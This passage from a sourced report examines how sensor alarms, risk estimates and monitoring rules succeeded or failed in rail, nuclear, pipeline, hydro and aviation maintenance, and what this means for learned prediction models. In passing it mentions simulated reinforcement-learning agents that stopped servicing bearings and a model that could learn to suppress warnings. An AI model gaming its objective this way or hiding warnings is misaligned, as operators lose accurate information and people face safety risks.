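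The calculation assumes that staff would still take the 200th alert seriously and that a driver at low speed would notice the break. According to the Civil Guard's April report, only one of 19 drivers who had crossed the section felt a jolt, so staff might have to inspect the track on foot after sending a slow train over it.

Adif might be able to reduce false alarms without losing the warning. The voltage drop at Adamuz began after a train passed, lasted for hours, and did not appear on the neighboring track. An alert that required all three would probably have fewer harmless causes than one based on voltage alone. Adif could test such a rule on stored readings from before the 44 known breaks and from sections without faults. The rule would still miss any break that barely changed the voltage.

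### When a more sensitive alarm misses more

If the extra false alarms from a lower threshold make staff less likely to respond, the number of faults they catch can fall. The share of faults caught is

faults caught = share the sensor flags × share of those warnings that staff act on

In this illustration, staff can't distinguish real warnings from false ones.

| Alarm setting | Faults flagged | Warnings acted on | Faults caught |
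|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| More sensitive | 95% | 60% | 57% |

The more sensitive alarm performs better when the sensor is tested alone, but in use the miss rate rises from 24% to 43%. It would lower the miss rate only if staff still acted on more than 80% of warnings.

The three accidents support this mechanism to different degrees. Singapore provides the most direct evidence, because the controller saw a correct warning and dismissed it as a false alarm. Even there, the investigators present desensitization only as a possibility, and they do not report how many earlier Null ID warnings were false. At Adamuz, doubts about the system's reliability had already kept it from producing an alert, so there was none for staff to ignore.

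The East Palestine derailment is evidence about analyst workload more than about false alarms. The analyst was busy with three other alerts, and the Federal Railroad Administration does not report whether those were false alarms. Adding more alerts without adding staff would have made the one from Salem easier to overlook. Requiring trains to stop for the existing alert could have prevented the accident, but it would also have stopped other trains, possibly many of them, for bearings that were sound.

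A learned model could help staff decide which warnings to look at first. If Norfolk Southern's software had ranked bearings by how sharply their readings had changed, the Salem alert might have appeared near the top of the analyst's list. But a model trained to predict which warnings staff will act on could hide important ones. If SMRT had trained such a model on records of controllers dismissing Null ID warnings, the model could have learned to hide them, and the controller might never have seen the reading of 118°C.

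## What energy investigations and plant data show

Staff in the rail cases had minutes or hours to act on a sensor reading. In the energy cases below, owners and regulators had months or years, and in two of them engineers calculated that waiting was safe. None of the cases involved a learned prediction model, but the engineers' calculations relied on assumptions similar to those a model might use.

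### Seven more weeks at Davis-Besse

In a pressurized water reactor such as Davis-Besse in Ohio, high-pressure water cools the nuclear fuel inside a steel vessel. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the vessel's lid, or head. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode the head if it leaks through a cracked nozzle.

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles in the reactor vessel head. If such a crack grew far enough, the pressure could blow the nozzle out of the head and let the coolant escape. In August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked plants at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait for its refueling outage, due to start on March 31, 2002,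 according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the US Congress's audit office. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until February 16 as a compromise.

To estimate the risk of waiting, the NRC multiplied the yearly chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a medium-sized loss of coolant by the chance that this would damage the reactor core:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

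The NRC estimated that the seven-week delay added about 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000, to the probability of core damage. Multiplying the yearly figure by 7/52 gives about 7 × 10⁻⁶, so the NRC's estimate was slightly low.

| Measure of added risk | NRC estimate | Guidance advised against approval above |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency, per year | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Core damage probability over the delay | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

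Both estimates exceeded the limits in the agency's own guidance, one by a factor of five and the other by a factor of ten. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary and they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. GAO's consultants suspected that some staff had confused the two measures. The seven-week probability would appear acceptable if someone mistakenly compared it with the yearly limit.

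After the shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles, one of them next to a cavity the size of a pineapple. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the pressure. The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

### The corrosion outside the calculation

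The NRC had calculated only the risk of a nozzle breaking off. GAO's consultants found that it had left out corrosion and lengthwise cracks, which can also leak. The agency had also given no uncertainty range, and the consultants thought a proper one would have been wide enough to make the estimate of questionable value.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated the risks over the year before the discovery. It put the chance of a nozzle blowing out at about 1%, half the earlier figure, and the chance of the corroded head failing at about 20%, mostly through small leaks. The 2001 estimate was therefore cautious about nozzle blowouts but left out head failure, which was about 20 times as likely.

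The 2005 analysis put the total added probability of core damage at 6 × 10⁻³ for the year, over 100 times the 2001 estimate. That total includes two unrelated defects in the emergency cooling system that nobody had considered in 2001, so the comparison is unfair to the NRC's original decision. The damaged head alone added more than 1 × 10⁻⁴, at least about twice the 2001 estimate.

The NRC had reason to consider corrosion because it had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could damage reactor parts, and tests had shown corrosion rates of up to four inches a year. At that rate, acid from a leak that began just after one refueling outage at Davis-Besse could eat through the reactor head to its lining in about 20 months, before the next outage.

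According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the agency and the industry judged in 1993 that inspectors would notice leaks before serious corrosion developed. The leak that caused the cavity was probably about 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of the limit for unidentified leaks, and had probably lasted six to eight years. Even at four inches a year, the acid would have removed only about half an inch more steel during the seven-week delay, so the delay probably mattered less than the years of poor inspections before it.

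### Production pressure

The NRC found many signs that FirstEnergy had put production ahead of safety. During refueling outages, staff left boric acid on the head because the restart schedule limited how much they could clean. For more than a decade, mainly because of cost, the company also put off modifying the structure around the head to make inspection easier, so inspectors had to look through openings of five by seven inches. These choices saved outage time or money but hid the damage.

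The NRC's commissioners and its Inspector General disagreed about whether money influenced the agency's own decision. The Inspector General concluded that a desire to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy drove the delay "in large part". Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse*, rejected this on behalf of the commissioners. He wrote that expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern about the nozzle cracks over the short delay, and that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. He thought it unfair to judge the decision by corrosion the staff did not know about.

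Meserve's defense is reasonable for the nozzle cracks, but it does not explain why the estimate left out a known type of damage. GAO found no records to support or refute the Inspector General's conclusion, because the NRC had not documented key meetings, including the one where it made the decision.

The standard of evidence also favored waiting. The NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order the plant to shut down for violating its leakage limits, but only a shutdown could provide that proof. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. Under the smoothing formula from the section on training, six out of six gives a 7/8 probability, or about 88%, that the next reactor has them too.

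The NRC also relied on information from FirstEnergy. The company's nuclear unit later agreed to pay $28 million. It admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements to keep the plant running past December 31, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*.

### A recorded crack in Michigan

On July 25, 2010, Enbridge's Line 6B oil pipeline burst in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. Enbridge did not discover the rupture for more than 17 hours and restarted the line twice in the meantime, according to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by 2012.

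Five years earlier, a contractor had sent an ultrasonic tool through the pipe to look for cracks. It recorded six in the segment that later burst, including one 51.6 inches long where the rupture occurred. Enbridge did not dig up the segment. Inside Climate News' *Federal Agency Blames ‘Complete Breakdown of Safety at Enbridge’* (2012) reports that the problem was serious enough to merit excavation but was misinterpreted as a minor defect.

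The misinterpretation began with a label. Algorithms selected and sized the tool's signals, then an analyst decided what type of feature each one was. Enbridge had separate excavation rules for two types:

| Label | Enbridge dug up the pipe if |
|---|---|
| Crack-like, meaning a single crack | Its calculated failure pressure was below 1.25 times the maximum operating pressure |
| Crack field, meaning a colony of stress corrosion cracks | The longest crack exceeded 2.5 inches, or the depth was 25% to 40% of the wall |

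The contractor reported all six features as crack-like. The NTSB later found that the rupture had grown from many small cracks that linked together, most likely starting as stress corrosion. This is the type of damage the crack-field rule was meant to catch. One of the six features had a reported depth of 25% to 40%, so the rule would have required Enbridge to dig.

The rule for single cracks depended on a calculation, and Enbridge's inputs made the pipe look stronger than it was. Enbridge used the tool's reported wall thickness of 0.285 inches for the segment, but the original wall was 0.254 inches thick. Enbridge also made no allowance for the tool's 0.02-inch margin of error.

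The tool also usually measured a crack from the bottom of any shallow corrosion, so an engineer had to add the depth of the corrosion to the tool's measurement. The contractor had not explicitly told Enbridge this. A 2004 inspection had found corrosion up to 0.087 inches deep at the rupture site, but Enbridge had no clear procedure requiring its corrosion engineers to share their data with the team assessing cracks.

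The next table adds these corrections to the reported crack depth at the rupture. It uses the top of the reported 12% to 25% range and the deepest corrosion, so the 2005 totals are worst cases.

| Estimate | Depth | Share of the original wall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2005, top of the range | 0.071 in | 28% |
| With the tool's margin of error | 0.091 in | 36% |
| With the corrosion found in 2004 | 0.178 in | 70% |
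| Measured after the rupture | 0.213 in | 84% |

By Enbridge's rule, leaving the segment in the ground implied that it could withstand at least 780 pounds per square inch. It burst at 486, below its normal limit of 624.

To schedule the next inspection, Enbridge halved the shortest calculated time to failure of any remaining crack, as aircraft engineers often do. The result was longer than the legal maximum of five years, so the maximum applied. Enbridge was carrying out that inspection when the pipe burst. Halving the calculated time did not compensate for underestimating the cracks' initial size.

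A stricter pressure threshold might have helped, although it would have depended on the same faulty inputs and might have missed this segment too. Enbridge dug up corroded pipe if its calculated failure pressure was below 1.39 times the operating limit. Using the same factor for cracks would have increased the number of crack-like features it had to excavate from 29 to 61 of the 929 on its list. The cleanup cost $767 million, so if one of the 32 extra excavations had prevented the rupture, Enbridge could have spent up to about $24 million on each and still broken even.

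Enbridge's excavations could have exposed the errors in its calculations. Its field staff had instructions to add the depth of corrosion to the depth of a crack, but in 2005 the company had no process for using their findings in its crack assessments. Federal rules set a 180-day repair deadline for a suspected crack only after an excavation had confirmed it, so, as at Davis-Besse, the operator had to investigate before it could get the proof that would have forced it to act.

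The NTSB later asked a pipeline research group to write procedures for evaluating pipes with both corrosion and cracks. The procedures were to account for the inspection tools' margins of error and how often the tools miss or misidentify defects.

### Vibration at five times the limit

On August 17, 2009, a 1,500-ton section of a turbine unit broke loose from its bolts at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Siberia and shot 14 meters into the air. Water flooded the plant, and 75 workers died (Claims Journal, 2009). Russia's Investigative Committee, which handled the criminal case, reported that vibration at the turbine bearing had reached 840 microns, when the permitted maximum was 160.

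Several people could have acted on the vibration. According to the Committee, an official had rated it "satisfactory" when signing off repairs earlier that year. The Committee also accused two members of the equipment monitoring service of deliberately rating the unit higher than it deserved, and accused their head of ignoring the vibration when it more than tripled. These are the prosecution's claims, and they don't establish why staff kept the unit running.

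Demand from the grid added to the strain. After a fire at another plant, a dispatcher transferred that plant's load to Sayano-Shushenskaya, which also took over adjusting output to match changes in demand. The night before the accident, total output swung between 2,800 and 4,400 megawatts, with the largest swings at the failing unit, according to Water Power Magazine. Control room staff did not consider vibration when making operating decisions.

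Russia's industrial safety regulator blamed metal fatigue in the bolts, caused by the vibration. But its report did not explain the enormous upward force or the damage to the other units, and the regulator withdrew it a few months later (IAHR, 2020). The evidence that the unit was running far above its limit is therefore stronger than the evidence that vibration alone caused the accident.

The 160-micron limit should have been a hard constraint, but staff could override it by rating the vibration as acceptable. An automatic shutdown would have been harder to override, although it could have cut power at a bad moment for the grid.

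### A legal duty to balance

US nuclear law requires operators to weigh preventing failures against keeping equipment available. Under the Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3), plants must review their maintenance at least once per refueling cycle, and at least every 24 months. The NRC requires the aim of preventing failures to be "appropriately balanced against the objective of minimizing unavailability". Where practical, the review must consider industry-wide experience.

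The rule concerns the availability of plant equipment, much of which exists for safety, not the amount of electricity sold, so it doesn't permit plants to trade safety for output. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Maintenance* explains the trade-off for standby safety equipment. Servicing a backup pump while the reactor runs can reveal a hidden fault, but the pump can't respond to an emergency during the work. Too little or too much maintenance can therefore leave the reactor without its backup.

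For example, the standby device from the section on uptime develops hidden failures at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and each test is assumed to take it out of service for eight hours. The λτ/2 formula gives the share of time the device has an undetected failure.

| Test interval | Failed unnoticed | Out for testing | Total unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.07% | 1.10% | 1.17% |
| 4 months | 0.29% | 0.27% | 0.57% |
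| 1 year | 0.88% | 0.09% | 0.97% |
| 3 years | 2.63% | 0.03% | 2.66% |

The best test interval depends heavily on whether the operator is trying to maximize the availability of the device or of the whole plant. Testing about every four months keeps the device ready for the largest share of the time. In the earlier example, maximizing the plant's uptime led to an interval of about three years for the same device, which would leave it unavailable almost five times as often.

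Plants sort equipment by performance. Under an early industry guideline published by the NRC, equipment that performs acceptably goes into category (a)(2) and stays under the normal preventive maintenance program. Equipment that performs unacceptably goes into category (a)(1), and the plant has to set goals for improving it. Standby equipment and equipment important to risk have their own performance criteria, while plants judge the rest by overall plant performance.

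The criteria can include limits on the number of failures that maintenance should have prevented and on the share of time equipment is out of service. One plant asked whether it could set both limits at zero. The NRC replied that it could if it had an adequate technical justification. However, if no time out of service is allowed, removing equipment from service for even one useful test could count as poor performance. Setting both limits at zero could therefore discourage the maintenance needed to prevent failures.

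The rule does not specify how many hours of unavailability are justified to prevent one failure. Plants have to make that judgment themselves, and they can get it wrong if they overlook a type of failure, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. The newer section 53.715 repeats the requirement, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Power Magazine reported that, in July 2026, the NRC proposed changes to several parts of its regulations, including the two that contain these maintenance rules.

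### Testing fault detectors on wind turbines

Data on learned fault detectors are easier to find for wind turbines, whose operators collect large amounts of sensor data. But *CARE to Compare* (2024) reports that many publications present only a few cases in which a detector succeeded. Readers of those studies can't tell how often the same detector missed a fault or raised a false alarm.

The paper provides a broader test, with 89 years of combined operating data from 36 turbines on three wind farms. The data include 44 periods leading up to a known fault and 51 periods of normal operation. Researchers can use the normal periods to count false alarms, which accident investigations rarely allow.

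The paper also introduces a score called CARE, for coverage, accuracy, reliability and earliness. A detector scores higher if it finds anomalies, recognizes normal operation, raises few false alarms and warns early. These aims can conflict, because a more sensitive detector will often warn earlier but raise more false alarms. False alarms are expensive if each one means sending a crew to an offshore turbine.

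A detector that catches most faults early and reliably may get a good combined score even if the few it misses could bring down a blade. An operator concerned about safety would have to check the misses separately.

Faults are also probably much more common in this test than in service. Suppose a detector catches 40 of the 44 faults and raises false alarms in five of the 51 normal periods. About 89% of its alarms would be correct. In a fleet where only 2% of periods led to a fault, about 16% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Staff would have to investigate about six alarms to find one fault, and might start ignoring them.

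The CARE score measures detection, not savings or safety. A high score could justify using a detector alongside existing inspections, but it would not show that a wind farm could safely inspect its turbines less often. To find that out, the operator would need to know which faults the inspections catch that the detector misses.

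## Trials in which regulators let monitoring replace inspections

When a company asks to replace inspections with monitoring, its regulator has to decide whether the company can safely inspect less often. The wind-turbine tests could not show this. The largest current trial is on US freight railroads. Its equipment measures the track and compares each reading with fixed limits, so it doesn't test a learned prediction model. But the railroads may inspect less only while a defect count stays low, which gives them an incentive to keep the count low. A company whose prediction model was judged on such a count would have the same incentive.

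### What the railroads asked for and what they got

On most busy US main lines, inspectors must check the track twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle. In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads (AAR) asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to reduce this to twice a month. In return, railroads would run a track geometry measurement system over the lines every month. These systems use lasers and other sensors on a railcar to measure the distance between the rails, their alignment and their relative height. On December 5, 2025, FRA (2025) granted a five-year waiver on stricter terms than the AAR had proposed.

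| Requirement | Normal rule | Railroads' request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry runs | None on most lines | Monthly | Monthly |
| Response to a severe geometry defect | Immediate | Within 48 hours | Immediate |
| Response to other geometry defects | Immediate | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Return to full inspection if defects exceed the limits | – | After two months in a row | From the next inspection week |

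FRA chose weekly inspections because that was the most common frequency in its earlier test programs. It will review the first year's results before deciding whether railroads can inspect even less often.

The response deadlines start when a qualified employee validates the reading, not when the railcar takes it. FRA requires railroads to validate readings promptly but does not specify how many hours they have. A railroad with too few reviewers could therefore leave a defect unprotected for days and still meet the 24-hour deadline.

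The waiver's effect is clearest for defects that the geometry system can't measure, such as a loose fastening. Suppose one becomes visible two weeks before it could derail a train, and an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing it on each visit. If the visits are independent, inspectors would miss 6% of such defects with four visits under the normal rule, 25% with two visits under the waiver, and 50% with the single visit that the railroads requested. The monthly geometry run would help only if the rail had already moved.

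### A limit that depends on the size of the group

FRA sorts track into classes by maximum speed, with tighter tolerances for faster track. Freight trains may run at 60 mph on class 4 track, 40 mph on class 3 and 25 mph on class 2. A condition counts as a geometry defect if the railroad would have to lower the track's class by at least one to comply with the rules, and as a severe, or "multiclass drop", defect if it would have to lower it by two or more.

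The waiver allows at most 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles of automated testing. If a group of lines exceeds either limit, the railroad must return to two visual inspections a week on every line in the group until both rates are within the limits. This rule works like the hard constraints described in the section on training.

A railroad could cheat by lowering the speed limit on a whole line, for example from 60 to 40 mph, just before a run. Looser tolerances apply at the lower speed, so some defects would no longer count. FRA bans blanket speed restrictions that a railroad lifts after the run without doing maintenance, but it encourages railroads to slow trains over track they know is poor, as long as the restriction stays until they have repaired the track.

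How a railroad groups its lines also affects whether it stays within the limits. The limit for severe defects amounts to one per 1,000 miles tested. According to the track workers' union, BMWED, Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups, averaging 220 miles each. If the railroad tests a group of that size once a month, one severe defect gives it a rate of about 4.5 per 1,000 miles, more than four times the limit. Even a group whose true defect rate was half the limit would exceed the limit by chance in about one month in ten.

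CSX put all 40 of its subdivisions into one group. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reports that in April 2026, before its waiver began, the railroad tested 26,730 miles and found 60 geometry defects and one severe defect. At that mileage, CSX could find 26 severe defects in a month and stay within the limit. If 20 of them were on one subdivision with average mileage, that subdivision would have 30 times the permitted rate and still qualify for fewer inspections.

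The limits are thus stricter for a railroad that reports small areas separately than for one that combines them. FRA asks railroads to consider traffic and operations when they group areas, and lets them change the groups only once a year. It could remove this difference by also setting a limit for each subdivision, perhaps averaged over several months to reduce the effect of chance.

More frequent testing lowers the measured rate too. In April, CSX tested enough miles to cover its 4,516 miles of waiver track about six times. If one run at the end of the month had found the same 60 defects, the rate would have been 1.33 per 100 miles instead of 0.22. Part of the lower rate would reflect a real improvement, since frequent runs let a railroad find and repair defects sooner. But comparing railroads by this figure requires knowing how often each one tests.

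The limits apply only to track geometry, which is their largest gap. A railroad with well-aligned rails but rotting ties would keep its permission to inspect less. FRA does require monthly reports on all defects and derailments, and it can pause the waiver for any railroad, even one that meets every condition. But officials would have to notice the problem and act on it, whereas a geometry failure restores full inspections automatically.

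### Where the 26% figure comes from

The union BMWED argues that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that the other 74% need a human. The figure is a share of defect types. In *Written Testimony of Tony Cardwell*, the union's president told Congress that inspectors look for 23 types of defect and that six of them (26%) are geometry defects (Cardwell, 2025).

The figure is therefore a share of defect categories rather than a measured detection rate, and it would be the same whether geometry defects made up 1% or 90% of the defects on the track. SMART-TD, another rail union, worded the claim more carefully in *Fewer eyes mean more derailments*, which says that the systems miss 73% of defect types.

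BMWED reports counts that the railroads submitted to FRA before their waivers began, and these give a better idea of the share. The last column assumes that every defect the machines found was a geometry defect. It gives an upper limit, because inspectors and machines may have reported some of the same defects.

| Railroad | Defects found by inspectors | Of these, geometry | Found by automated runs | Geometry as a share of all finds, at most |
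|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 | 11% |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 | 8% |
| CSX | 252 | 0 | 60 | 19% |

By these figures, geometry accounts for less than 26% of the defects found, so the union may have understated its case. But the count gives a missing bolt the same weight as a badly misaligned curve. It would be more useful to know the share of dangerous defects each method could detect, or the share of derailments it could prevent. Cardwell says the geometry systems can't detect the defects behind most track-caused derailments, but he gives no breakdown.

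Even the railroads' own association, AAR (2025), says that human inspectors are the most effective way to check vegetation, turnouts (where one track splits into two) and frogs (the pieces that let wheels cross another rail). After a 2021 derailment in Joplin, Montana, killed three passengers, the NTSB found more broadly that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track", according to a letter from two senior Democrats on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2025).

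However, inspectors can miss visible defects. On February 2, 2026, a commuter train derailed outside Toronto's Union Station because screws were missing from the track. Loriggio (2026), in *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment*, reports that screws were loose, missing or degraded across nine consecutive ties and that the rail had shifted about 3.5 cm. This is only one case, but it involved fastenings, which the union lists among the things that people need to inspect by eye. A geometry run might have caught the shift if the rail had moved before the train arrived.

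### The railroads' case

The railroads argue that automated runs find defects earlier, that fewer visual inspections mean fewer injuries to inspectors, and that the change makes operations more efficient. The evidence that machines find more geometry defects is good. BNSF's automated runs found 4.6 times as many as its inspectors did (see the table above), and CSX's inspectors found none in almost 57,000 miles. BMWED itself accepted that automated cars found more defects than visual inspections did, according to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*.

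The advantage of automated inspection is smaller than some claims suggest. According to BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), AAR has relied on a claim that automated inspections find 200 defects for every one that a person finds. BNSF's and Union Pacific's figures are far below that ratio, even for geometry defects alone. BNSF's inspectors reported at least 42 severe geometry defects, while its automated runs reported ten. This may be because inspectors visit the track more often, but it suggests that automated inspection alone is not yet enough, even for severe geometry defects.

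The railroads' main evidence comes from the test programs that began in 2018. On BNSF's route between Los Angeles and Chicago, the rate of geometry defects was 63% lower over three months of 2021 than a year earlier, Trains reported. An AAR spokesman told Leffler, in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, that the reduction reached 90% in some cases. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as heavier maintenance spending, but frequent measurement followed by prompt repair should lower the rate.

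However, railroads can get this benefit without inspecting less. They are already allowed to run automated systems as often as they like and need a waiver only to reduce visual inspections, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*. The test programs changed the amount of automated testing, and several railroads never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum, so a fall in geometry defects is little evidence of what happens when visual inspections are reduced.

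FRA's 2024 proposal, *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections*, would have required large and medium-sized freight railroads, as well as intercity and commuter passenger railroads, to make automated inspection runs at set frequencies. According to Cardwell, it would also have kept two visual inspections a week, and the railroads opposed it as too onerous. He takes this as a sign that they mainly want to save labor. They could reply that they need the savings from fewer visual inspections to pay for frequent automated runs.

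A stronger argument for the cut is that inspectors could spend their time where machines can't help. Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* says that 60% to 80% of the non-geometry defects inspectors found in the pilots were in turnouts and other special trackwork. Inspectors who concentrated on those places could find more defects per hour. But the other 20% to 40% were elsewhere, and the waiver allows fewer visits to turnouts too, without requiring railroads to spend the saved hours there.

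The railroads argue that fewer visual inspections would reduce injuries because inspectors would spend less time on the track. The Reason Foundation, citing an industry analysis, reports that this time fell by about a quarter in the pilots after visual inspections dropped to once a week. Injuries would also fall by about a quarter if they are proportional to time on the track, but that is an assumption. FRA wrote that it needs data to confirm all three of the railroads' claims, but it made collecting the data optional, and CSX declined. A railroad can therefore use the waiver for five years without testing the claims made to justify it.

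FRA could isolate the effect of fewer inspections by randomly assigning similar lines to one or two visual inspections a week, with the same automated runs on both groups. Under the waiver, railroads choose the lines, and if they choose their best track, the results may not apply to the rest of the network. The section on acceptance tests discusses how much data such a comparison would need.

### The first months of use

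Union Pacific began inspecting less on March 29, 2026, and BNSF's southern lines followed on April 5. CSX was due to start on July 1 and BNSF's northern lines on July 5. BMWED estimates that these lines make up nearly a third of the track of the largest US railroads.

Most of the published monthly figures come through the union, which opposes the waiver. In the first month, inspectors on BNSF's southern lines reported 2,560 defects and automated runs reported 157. On Union Pacific, the counts were about 610 and 90. These add up to about 3,170 and 247, but the union's letter of June 10 gives first-month totals of 3,573 and 454. Inspectors reported more defects than automated runs in both sets of totals, by a ratio of about 13 to 1 in the first and about 8 to 1 in the second.

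BMWED presents that ratio as evidence against the waiver. The ratio shows that inspectors still find many defects that machines don't, but most of these are probably of kinds the machines were never meant to find. The union also says that inspectors found defects where an automated run had already passed. Whether the machine failed depends on how many of these were geometry defects and whether they developed after the run.

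A steady defect count would not show that the cut in inspections was harmless. Inspectors on Union Pacific's waiver lines reported 645 defects in the period before the waiver and about 610 in the first month. If inspectors eventually find every defect, halving visits leaves the monthly count about the same, but each defect stays in the track longer. FRA would learn more by estimating how long each defect had been there, perhaps from its size when found.

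Three Union Pacific routes exceeded the severe-defect limit in the first month, which should have returned them to two inspections a week. The groups are so small that a single severe defect on each route could have put it over the limit. The union also counted three derailments on the railroad's waiver lines in just over a month. It is hard to judge the waiver from these derailments without knowing their causes or how many those lines usually have. BNSF's first submission contained no derailment data.

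BNSF reported more than 1,000 miles of track that went entirely untested, and Union Pacific more than 100, according to the union's letter. The defect rate leaves out both these miles and any defects on them, so they can't raise it. FRA requires railroads to report these gaps, and BMWED says the agency had to monitor whether the railroads kept up visual inspections there.

Inspectors who went to verify the defects reported by CSX's automated system could not locate 33% of them. Some may have been false alarms, but the railcar measures track under the weight of a train, and a rail that shifts under load may spring back before an inspector arrives. FRA's rule allows for this by requiring railroads to count a reading as a defect unless a qualified reviewer finds an error in the data, even if an inspector can't find the defect.

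Norfolk Southern has used the waiver more cautiously. The waiver took effect on August 2 for the railroad's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). Four trains derailed just west of the city in 2026, two of them after that date. The railroad told the newspaper that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and used automated runs only as a supplement. Neither the derailments nor any good results from the line are therefore evidence about whether reducing inspections is safe.

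### Maintenance credit for aircraft

Aviation regulators permit monitoring to replace inspections only for particular tasks. The FAA circular *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022, editorially updated December 2025) describes how US airlines can obtain maintenance credit. Maintenance credit means using monitoring as the sole source of information to decide that a system is fit to fly, or to change the interval or scope of maintenance. The circular is not legally binding, and airlines may propose other ways to comply.

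The process starts with the part of the aircraft that the monitoring covers, which the circular calls the root system. If sensors measure tire pressure, the root system is the tires, and credit could replace a manual pressure check. The airline would still have to look for cuts in the rubber. The rail waiver is much broader, because it allows geometry measurements to reduce an inspection that covers 17 other kinds of defect.

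The manufacturer, or another company that holds the design approval, then classifies the root system by how serious its failure would be. This classification determines how often the sensors must take readings, how reliable the data link must be and how much data may be missing. If the monitoring fulfills a legal requirement, such as a mandatory life limit or a safety order, the classification is automatically "critical". The circular sets no minimum detection rate and leaves performance standards to the design approval holder.

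An airline must notify its FAA office at least 90 days before it uses monitoring for credit. It must also plan for lost data. Staff or software should identify a gap as early as possible, and a technician may have to carry out the traditional task instead, so the airline has to keep the tools, instructions and trained staff for a job it rarely performs. If it doesn't keep them, it will be under pressure to assume that equipment is sound when data is missing.

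The circular sets stricter rules for relaxing an alert level than for tightening it. An airline may replace a brake at 5% wear remaining when the manufacturer's alert level is 2%, because that is more cautious. It can relax an approved alert level only if the system has certification for credit and the change goes through an approved reliability program. This difference suits decisions about deferring maintenance, because excess caution mainly costs money.

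Monitoring may not substitute for a Required Inspection Item. The term covers only work that could endanger the aircraft if done wrongly, and a second qualified person must check that work. The rule preserves that check, but it doesn't stop an airline from using monitoring to postpone a scheduled search for wear or cracks.

Some airlines must also report faults that the system should have caught but didn't, and alerts that a workshop could not confirm. Missed faults are hard to find once monitoring has replaced the inspection, because they come to light only when the part fails or someone opens the area for another reason. Inspecting a small random sample of aircraft in the traditional way would make it possible to keep estimating the miss rate.

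### Monitoring in the first maintenance schedule

Manufacturers and airlines can also build monitoring into an aircraft type's maintenance schedule from the start. Using a method called MSG-3, working groups with regulators present consider how each system could fail, whether the crew would notice and whether safety would suffer, then choose a task and an interval. Newer versions of the method let the groups name monitoring as an alternative to a scheduled task. The FAA circular gives the example of using monitoring to lengthen or shorten the task's interval.

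Examining failures one at a time should make it less likely that a dangerous part goes unnoticed because the fleet average is good. The method still depends on people following it, and they did not follow it when preparing the MSG-3 schedule on which Alaska Airlines based its last extension of the jackscrew greasing interval.

None of this was written specifically for learned models. A model that changes after retraining may need new approval, and its developers may struggle to explain why it missed a fault. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning that assists people or works with them, but not reinforcement learning, which was used to train the simulated agents that stopped servicing bearings.

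EASA's 2024 concept paper included an example in which a model schedules corrosion inspections according to each aircraft's exposure. EASA does not reject such uses, but it expects developers to show that their data represent the conditions in which the model will operate. For corrosion, the data would need to include aircraft that fly in humid or salty air, even if most of the fleet does not. The 2025 proposal is a first step toward detailed rules, and developers don't yet have a settled route to approval.

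### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers only some uses of maintenance prediction. It includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't list railways, aviation or oil pipelines. Separate provisions leave most requirements for AI in aircraft and trains to the laws for those sectors.

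For energy companies, whether a model counts as a safety component under the Act depends on what it does. The definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A model that decides when to inspect a gas pipeline for cracks could reasonably meet it, since a missed crack could lead to an explosion, but one that only orders spare parts probably would not. The classification is less clear for models that rank maintenance jobs by urgency and leave the decision to an engineer, and companies will have an incentive to describe their models this way.

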